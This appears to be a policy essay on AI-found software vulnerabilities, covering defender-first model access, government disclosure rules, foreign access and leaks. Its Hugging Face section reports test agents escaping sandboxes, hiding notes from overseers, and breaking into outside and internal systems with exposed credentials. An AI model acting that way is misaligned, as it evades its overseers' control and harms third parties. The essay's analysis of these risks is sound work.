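- If the vendor already knows about a flaw, the charter counts the flaw as publicly known. An agency that hears about it through a clearinghouse does not have to submit it, even if the patch is months away.
- Agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses. The June order makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. These are probably meant to protect the developer's secrets, but badly drafted terms could also cover the model's findings.

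The middle case is the most troubling for defender-first release. A maintainer who reports a flaw to a clearinghouse expects help fixing it, but nothing in the equities process would stop an intelligence agency from using the flaw in the meantime. Other rules might, such as a condition that agencies use clearinghouse reports only for defence. The government could remove the doubt by publishing such a condition.

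The process may also be too slow for AI. Its drafters expected agencies to submit flaws one at a time, but Anthropic's models had produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws by November. If an agency confirmed even 1,000 flaws during its 30 days, a board that discussed ten a week would need nearly two years to review them.

Early access for vendors weakens the argument for keeping a flaw secret. If a model finds a flaw for the NSA in September, it may well find it for the vendor in October, so the agency would lose little by disclosing it. The board already considers the chance of rediscovery, and AI raises that chance. But an agency that expects the vendor to find the flaw soon might use it quickly or try to delay the vendor's access to the model. The NSA's director also decides which models the framework covers, and combining these roles is uncomfortable even if nobody abuses them.

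### EternalBlue

EternalBlue shows what can happen when an agency keeps a flaw secret for too long. The exploit attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and the NSA used it for about five years before losing control of it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools taken from the agency. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

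On 12 May, malicious software called WannaCry used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

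Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry appeared, so slow installation was part of the cause. Some hospitals would still have been unpatched if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012. But they would have had five years to install the update or replace their old computers, and attackers would not have received a finished exploit from the NSA. The NSA reportedly gained a great deal of intelligence from EternalBlue, but outsiders cannot weigh that benefit against the damage because the intelligence is secret.

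An agency with a strong AI model could build a much larger collection of exploits. Each one it keeps is another that could be stolen, and the vendors may not know about any of them.

### The NSA, Cyber Command and CISA

Official texts give three agencies a role in early access or a route to it:

- **The NSA** helps design the framework, and its director sets the threshold for covered models, so it has an obvious need to test them.
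- **Cyber Command** carries out the military's operations in computer networks, including attacks, and has long had the same head as the NSA. Neither June text names it, but as part of the military it falls under the instruction to provide models "without delay".
- **CISA**, the civilian cybersecurity agency, also helps design the framework. The order tells it to help other agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

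These texts establish the agencies' roles but don't show which models each has received or what it has done with them. They also don't require the government to keep its defensive and offensive users apart. Of the three, only CISA has a mainly defensive job, and it serves the under-resourced organisations that earlier programmes had trouble reaching.

Offensive agencies could still help defenders. The NSA knows which flaws foreign governments are using and could tell vendors to fix those first. This is a good reason to give the NSA early access for defensive work, on the condition that it uses separate accounts and reports what it finds. A general instruction to provide models quickly does not include those conditions.

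### Who may decide who counts as a defender

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the events of June moved decisions about access out of open politics and into national security. But before June, private companies had mostly been making those decisions. An industry body could choose which defenders get access instead, as the Linux distributions do when they decide who may join their private mailing list. Whoever chooses could also publish criteria, and any organisation that met them could claim access.

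| Who or what decides | Accountability | Speed | Expertise | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mainly to owners and customers | Fast | Knows the model best, but knows less about secret threats | Only if the company offers one |
| Government | To Congress and the courts, if they can see the decision | Fast by letter, slow by regulation | Has secret intelligence, but may lack AI specialists | Possible in court, but slow and uncertain |
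| Industry body | To its members | Moderate | Knows software and suppliers well | Possible under its own rules |
| Published criteria | To anyone who can read them | Slow to write, then fast to apply | Depends on who writes and applies them | Easiest, because an applicant can point to the rule |

The government has the best claim to expertise about attackers. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI cites the government's classified intelligence, secure computers and links with other countries, which no company can replicate. But Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said officials had not hired the experts they needed and called the resulting process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

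The government's claim to accountability depends on openness. Tech Policy Press contrasts the June order with drug approvals and car safety, where officials publish criteria and keep records that courts can eventually review. Under the order, an intelligence agency makes the most important judgments. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a utility that officials left off a list could not sue under it. Commey counts political capture among the possible harms of restricted access, but his main calculation sets such harms at zero, which looks optimistic after June.

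The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the government to do less. It warned that later administrations would inherit any checkpoint and use it for political ends, and preferred that developers voluntarily let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models a few weeks before release. The America First Policy Institute, by contrast, wants to require developers to disclose systems once they are capable enough, at any stage of development. Cory Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military, objects to access rules in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), arguing that attackers use whatever works while defenders wait for authorisation. He concedes that verifying users doesn't remove the danger, since an intruder can steal a login.

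In much of this disagreement, people treat stopping a dangerous release and choosing who gets a model as one decision. Stopping a release may require secret evidence and action within hours, and only a government can order it. Choosing which hospitals, vendors and maintainers get a model is less urgent. The people choosing can write the rules before the model exists and publish them without helping attackers. The June measures gave officials both powers, so those who had stopped a release for security reasons also picked which organisations could resume using the model.

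Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Two pairs of House members introduced bills on frontier AI on 23 July, and MINT Research (2026) noted that the bills would give emergency authority to different parts of the government. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions and to require disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule them. That approach would suit the power to stop a release, but it would do less for a defender left off a list, who needs an answer before the head start is over.

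Published criteria with a quick appeal seem the best of the four options for choosing defenders, though someone still has to apply the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for such criteria and independent assessment. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests of models classified but publishing a simpler screen, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models. Criteria for defenders could work similarly. A small maker of clinic software, for example, could see which rule it had failed and ask for an exception in time to use the model.

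## Foreign vendors and foreign governments

All eleven named launch partners in Project Glasswing were based in the United States, but much of the world's important software comes from elsewhere. The Indian company Infosys, for example, makes Finacle, a widely used banking program. If a model finds a serious flaw in Finacle, banks in many countries must wait for Infosys to write the patch. Infosys can't start until it finds the flaw with such a model or someone else reports it. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* reported that Infosys was testing how vulnerable its software was to Mythos and wanted to develop patches for Finacle.

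### Requests for access in 2026

Indian companies were among the first to complain. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the payments companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked to test their own systems with the model. By late April the Indian government was negotiating with both Anthropic and Washington for "equitable" access to protect the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

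European officials made a similar case for their banks. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, urged the EU to demand access, arguing that banks could not otherwise test themselves against an attacker who had the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May without finding a solution. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that the White House was blocking Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. The NSA was already using the model, but US officials worried about misuse and thought the controls needed for a larger group did not yet exist.

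EU law gave the European Commission some claim to information about the model, but apparently no right to use it. A Commission spokesman said that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, which obliges it to assess and reduce risks even from a service it may not offer in Europe (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). The Commission received a technical briefing, but Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* described a remaining worry that American firms would learn of flaws before European ones.

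OpenAI offered the Commission its cyber model in May, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer was of limited value, because that version differed from the public model mainly in refusing fewer requests. Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Five days later, the EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly among the organisations joining Glasswing.

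Japan's three largest banks asked the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for access to Mythos when he visited Tokyo on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the American side signalled it would consider the request favourably. On 2 June, Japan's finance minister said that the government and several financial institutions had received access (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Indian organisations received access in the same expansion, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*, though officials would not name them.

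British banks still had no access to Mythos on 14 July. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that a government adviser called this a wake-up call for Britain to build its own AI capabilities. The banks could learn from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview how dangerous the model was, but those tests could not find the flaws in their code.

Foreign members also had to worry about losing access again. After US export controls cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June, India sought a guarantee against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that can affect Europe's technological sovereignty (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

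Some regulators were wary of the model itself. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that immediate, broad access could overwhelm the teams that handle security incidents at banks. This concern is reasonable, given how many findings Glasswing produced. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* reported a ban in India, which had lobbied for access.

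Most of these requests concerned banks, which run a lot of software they cannot patch. A bank with access to Mythos can find its own mistakes, but giving Infosys access could protect every bank that uses its Finacle software. A foreign vendor without access can still hear about a flaw from a Glasswing member, because Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May. Regulators had privately pressed for that change, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

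### China's 48-hour rule

Telling a vendor in a friendly country about a vulnerability carries the ordinary risk of a leak. In China, regulations that took effect in September 2021 also require companies to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand*, the main study of the rule, that it covers flaws in a company's own products and in products it uses, and that it generally bans researchers from publishing details before a patch exists. According to Binary Defense, researchers may tell the affected vendor abroad but no other foreign organisation.

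The best-known test of the rule involved Log4j, a free library that many programs use to record their activity. In late November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in it, later called Log4Shell, and followed normal coordinated disclosure by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the library. A month later, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry, according to the Atlantic Council. The US Cyber Safety Review Board worried that the reported penalty would discourage other researchers from following good practice (Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*).

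According to Cary and Del Rosso, the industry ministry must then share the report with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and passes reports to partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which is an intelligence agency, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hacking of an American health insurer.

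The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly, through a separate database that 151 companies supplied in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must submit at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, had already found signs that the ministry was delaying the database's publication of severe flaws while its own hackers used them.

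The evidence that hackers use reports made under the 2021 rule is more circumstantial. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws a year in its database of industrial equipment flaws from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso inferred that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to manufacturers, because CNCERT/CC would have published the flaws once patches came out. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry said the ministry told it nothing about flaws that others had found in its products.

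The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. But according to Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), reports to China's national database include code that demonstrates the flaw. An intelligence agency could start from that code to build an exploit.

The rule also applies to Western companies that do business in China, and a handful of foreign manufacturers of industrial equipment appear to comply, so leaving out Chinese vendors wouldn't close this route completely. Companies with staff in both China and the US may face conflicting duties. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* notes that US export rules can require a licence for work related to vulnerability disclosure, and few licensing offices are likely to answer within the two days the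 Chinese rule allows.

### A flaw in a Chinese-made router

Suppose a model finds a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a Chinese-made router used in two million Western homes. All the numbers in this example are invented. The finder tells the vendor, which informs the ministry on day 2 and releases a patch on day 60. Four-fifths of the routers install the patch immediately, and the other 400,000 never do.

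In the worst case, state hackers receive the report on day 2. One way to measure the danger is in router-days, counting each unpatched router once for every day that an attacker knows about the flaw. This gives 116 million router-days before the patch (2 million routers for 58 days) and 122 million in the rest of the year (400,000 routers for 305 days), for a total of 238 million.

If the finder stays silent, the count stays at zero until an attacker finds the flaw independently. After that, all two million routers are exposed every day. Silence is safer over the first year only if no attacker finds the flaw for at least 246 days. If an attacker does find it, the count then grows five times as fast as it would with the patch, and keeps growing into the next year.

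The calculation counts all homes equally, so it may overstate the benefit of notification. A state may care most about a few hundred routers belonging to officials or engineers, and could get what it wants from them in the first 58 days. But the state might already know about the flaw, in which case staying silent would keep it secret only from the vendor.

AI is making it riskier to leave vulnerabilities undisclosed for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. Chinese companies are also building their own tools. In June 2026 the security company 360 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, a capability it said China could not do without (AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). In 2017, its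 chief executive called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

### Ways to tell the vendor

Notifying on equal terms means giving the Chinese vendor the same report and deadline as an American one. This is the quickest way to get a patch, but it gives the ministry the report almost immediately. The finder can reduce that risk by including a tested patch. If the vendor released it on day 10, the number of router-days before the patch would fall from 116 million to 16 million.

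The finder could instead notify the vendor late, as Microsoft now does with some members of its early-warning programme. But unlike those members, the router's maker writes the patch, so late notice means a later or rushed patch unless the finder uses the delay to prepare the repair.

Publishing a mitigation, such as switching off remote administration, without details of the flaw would let users protect themselves before the patch arrives. Few households would read the advice, but internet providers could change the setting on routers they manage. Attackers would also learn which feature to examine. Project Zero (2019) argued that announcing a flaw's existence gives attackers little useful information. That is less reassuring now that a model can search a named component with little effort, and advice about a particular setting reveals more than a product's name does.

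An intermediary, such as a national response team, could organise protection across many companies. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how this worked in autumn 2026 for critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while companies including Cloudflare and Wiz helped prepare protections before disclosure. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then used the experience to write a five-stage plan, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

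This would be harder with the router. Outsiders could help repair PHP because its code is open, but many routers accept only updates signed by their maker. An intermediary could ask internet providers to block the attack, but it would eventually have to ask the Chinese vendor for the patch.

For a common household product, equal notice with a finished patch and a short deadline seems the best default. A few days' delay could be worthwhile if internet providers can use it to block attacks. Cary and Del Rosso advised against a US version of China's rule that companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, because the US government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks. They wanted the organisations that catalogue vulnerabilities to publish them faster, so that every security company could respond.

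### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Project Zero do not set separate terms for vendors in rival states. Anthropic's terms below apply to flaws it reports from January 2027. OpenAI's terms come from its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Google's come from *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) and Project Zero's earlier guidance.

| Developer | Who hears first | When it publishes | Main exceptions |
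|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The vendor or maintainer | After 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others, or when a patch comes out | A "compelling security-related reason" to change the date |
| OpenAI | Usually the vendor | No fixed deadline, and usually with the vendor's consent | It may tell response teams or US officials instead of the vendor |
| Google's Project Zero | The vendor | After 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Flaws under attack or already public, and rare special cases |

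In the router case, Project Zero's policy would give notice on equal terms. By default, Project Zero does not share reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and delay patches. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so and names the product, but gives no details (Willis, 2025).

OpenAI has the most freedom, because it could tell the US cybersecurity agency CISA about the router and never tell the manufacturer. Its policy allows this only "in certain circumstances", which it doesn't define, so a Chinese vendor cannot know whether to expect a report.

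Anthropic's policy might not cover the router's own software, because it applies to closed-source programs only where Anthropic is authorised to examine them. The policy would cover open-source components inside the router, and an outside coordinator could help if their maintainers didn't reply within 15 days.

The November 2026 update to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists Samsung in South Korea and Ittiam in India with the same 90-day deadline as Apple and Microsoft. It lists no company based in China, so it doesn't show how Google handles that harder case. Ten of Samsung's listed fixes took between 36 and 94 days. Those ten would have missed the 30-day deadline planned for 2028, as would nine of Apple's eleven fixes.

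### Code that all sides run

Much of the argument over whom to tell about a vulnerability matters less for open-source software. A Chinese router and an American one may both use Linux and the same library for encrypted connections. When the maintainers release a patch, manufacturers in both countries and hostile governments can all get it the same day. The maintainers could not limit it to friendly users without making the project closed-source.

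Log4Shell is an example of how this openness helps defenders. A researcher in China found the flaw, volunteers at an American foundation fixed it, and users everywhere could install the patch. If Western developers stopped telling Chinese maintainers about flaws, they could expect fewer reports in return. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it had been receiving far fewer reports from China since the rule took effect.

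Fixing a flaw in shared code for everyone also protects hostile governments' computers, which is the kind of trade-off the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process weighs. But leaving the flaw unpatched would also expose Western hospitals and homes.

For a defender-first release to serve everyone, it has to include searching foreign projects for flaws as well as sharing patches. Glasswing's members have good reason to examine the open-source code in their own products, but less reason to examine a library used mainly by Chinese or Indian manufacturers. That library's flaws can still reach Western homes inside imported routers and cameras.

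## Leaks during the defender-only period

Attackers can catch up with the chosen defenders by learning about the flaws those defenders have found, using the restricted model without permission, or copying the model itself.

### What a patch gives away

Every patch leaks the vulnerability it fixes, because attackers can compare the software before and after the patch, a technique called patch diffing. Landolt and colleagues note that the changed part often shows exactly where the flaw is, so the attacker only has to build the exploit.

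Researchers can measure how quickly this happens in two ways. They can time how long a person or a model takes to turn a patch into a working exploit. Landolt and colleagues, citing other researchers, say this time has fallen from days or weeks to hours, which fits what Axios reported about Mythos Preview in 2026. Researchers can also count the days between the patch and the first observed attack, a number that is negative if the attack comes first. In July 2025, attackers began trying to exploit SharePoint the day before Microsoft released its patches, possibly because of a leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme.

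Neither measure is enough on its own. An exploit that takes hours to build may not lead to an attack for weeks, because the attacker still has to find targets. An early attack may come from someone who found the flaw without looking at the patch.

The time attackers need to build an exploit matters because users install patches slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics run the document program from the first section and 50 of them install the patch each day. If attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, 300 clinics are still exposed when they finish. Counting each unpatched clinic once for every day that attackers have the exploit gives 900 clinic-days of exposure. If attackers need only six hours, almost every clinic is exposed and the total is about 9,750 clinic-days, nearly eleven times as many. Finding the flaw early helps the company write and test a better patch,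 but it doesn't reduce this exposure, because clinics start installing the patch and attackers start building the exploit only when the patch comes out.

### Announcing a discovery without describing it

In December 2026, officials had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses that no single vendor could patch. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

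The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery. He said it was separate from a theoretical attack on newer encryption that Anthropic had published that week. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He left it to the NSA to say who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

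Even without those details, the announcements are useful to attackers. A foreign intelligence service knows that a weakness exists and that experts believe it is real. It also knows that AI companies reported it, so it has more reason to spend computing time on a similar search. Project Zero's argument that announcing a flaw reveals little is weaker here, because a fairly small number of algorithms protect most internet traffic.

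The NSA's guidance may narrow the search further. The agency tells operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. For systems that cannot switch yet, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. But the agency doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, and the government had never approved them for national security systems, so an attacker could only guess that they were broken.

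Staying silent would also have done harm. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already recorded. Each month that operators delay switching therefore leaves more messages open to later decryption, and many operators would not have hurried without a warning. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had quantum-resistant protection, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If he is right, the warning helps everyone who still has to switch, and the hint is useful mostly to a few well-funded states.

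### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented leak of access to a restricted model began on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person with knowledge of the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly got in using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) described the forum as a private Discord chat.

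Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The public learned of the access from someone who spoke to a journalist, and Anthropic's wording suggests that its own monitoring may not have found it first. The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, in which case monitoring designed to catch attacks would have had little to detect.

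The reported route was also through a contractor, not one of the defenders Anthropic had chosen. A programme's member count therefore understates how many people could leak access, since testers, cloud providers and other suppliers may have it too.

A more serious allegation, that a China-linked group accessed Mythos, has weaker support. In June, Albergotti (2026) cited one person who said the government had restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected such access. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Luke James of Tom's Hardware reported that the company at the centre of the dispute was SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier. SK Telecom denied any ties to China and said the anonymous claims "lack verified facts".

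### Stolen and resold accounts

Criminals already steal access to ordinary models on a large scale. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes findings from break-ins at several cloud and AI providers, which Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant investigated. In some cases, the thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, so one such day on a Glasswing member's account could pay for at least five searches of that size.

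Other people sell access openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants resell Claude and ChatGPT, which their developers do not allow in China. The tenants advertise on ordinary shopping and messaging sites, take payment in yuan and pass each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad.

Someone who buys or steals an ordinary account still faces the public safeguards. An account in a restricted programme is more dangerous because it may have few safeguards, but it should also be easier to protect. The developer knows who the members are and can require stricter login checks.

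### Copying the model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without an account, remove its refusals and use it indefinitely, while the developer sees none of the requests. Getting suitable hardware can still be a serious obstacle. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its largest model, Kimi K3. A state or a large company could run a stolen model of similar size, but few criminals could without renting or stealing computing power.

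Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. Someone sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model usually learns only some of the original's abilities, but the original's developer can't take them back.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

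The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own research. The accusation concerns American models in general, so it does not show that anyone distilled a model while only defenders had it.

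Resold accounts can supply the training data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reported that resellers kept prices low partly by selling records of customers' requests and the model's answers to train other models. Some also secretly substituted a different model for Claude, so a company that bought their records might be training on a weaker model's answers.

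A restricted model should be harder to distil because fewer accounts can use it, and an account that suddenly sent millions of requests would stand out. But someone who wanted to copy only one skill, such as writing exploits, would probably need fewer answers than someone copying the whole model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company before any outside defender had access to the model. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, its usual test of exploit writing, without the safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an internal research model as the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

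The models were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated computers without internet access. They could reach one internal server, which supplied software packages. In May, during training, copies of the research model began leaving notes for one another on that server, and soon found a way to reach the internet through it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a later security incident didn't know how significant it was. In early July, after heavy use by the agents made the server fail, they rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and testing resumed.

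By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and their internet access. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online, then combined them with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on its servers. Over the next few days they spread to dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

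Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's test required. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answer.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. The company's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To reconstruct it, the responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials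 in the evidence from reaching another company. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network. They gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another internal model found material from the agents' earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator login. OpenAI had not been monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. In August, it concluded that its current monitoring system, which it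 had improved with hindsight from the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Stricter account controls would not have prevented the intrusion, because nobody stole the model or used it without permission. Defenders had no head start against the intrusion, because the developer's own testing came before any of them received access. OpenAI (2026) called the research model a prototype it had never intended to release, so defenders would not have received it under an ordinary staged release. OpenAI has since locked the model away and tightened its sandboxes and monitoring.

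Hugging Face also could not use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions until OpenAI added it to Trusted Access for Cyber after the intrusion. A developer cannot predict which organisations will need help, so it needs a way to approve a defender within hours during an attack. Otherwise, defenders need to have their own capable model ready before an attack, as Hugging Face recommended.

### Which leaks end the head start

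If one finding leaks, the chosen defenders lose their head start on that flaw but can still repair the others. A leak of many findings at once would be much worse. This could happen, for example, if someone broke into the system where a developer stores its unpublished reports. Attackers would then have the results of the model's search without needing the model.

The longer unauthorised access goes unnoticed, the more it shortens the head start. The developer can close the account, but the intruder keeps any flaws already found. In the Mythos Preview case, two weeks would have been enough to search several large programs for flaws if the group had wanted to. Distillation can also shorten the head start, and closing the accounts doesn't undo it, because the copier keeps the trained model.

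If someone steals the model's weights, defenders lose their head start over the thief as soon as the thief can run the model, and over everyone else with the necessary hardware if the thief publishes the weights. A secret theft may be more dangerous to defenders than publication, because the developer would keep withholding the model from most of them while at least one attacker was using it. A developer that discovers a stolen account should close it, and can usually keep access restricted. But if it has good reason to think someone has taken the weights, it should quickly give many more defenders access, even if it cannot prove the theft.

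## How far open-weight models lag behind

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. It roughly limits how long a developer can keep an ability from attackers by restricting its own model. Even if the developer protects its weights and accounts perfectly, another company may end the defenders' head start by publishing the weights of a model that is just as good.

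### How testers measure the lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open model and several older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the closest scores, and count the time between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months.

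This method measures the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which may differ from the time an open model will need to match today's best closed model. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 50 in January, 55 in March and 80 in April. An open model that scores 55 in July is four months behind by this method. But if open models gain only 5 points every two months, they won't reach 80 until the following May, 13 months after the closed model did. A longer wait like this was a real possibility in 2026, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April.

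### AISI's July study

The most detailed measurement is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. AISI sorted them by who could typically solve them: 18 suited someone technical with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

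AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test.

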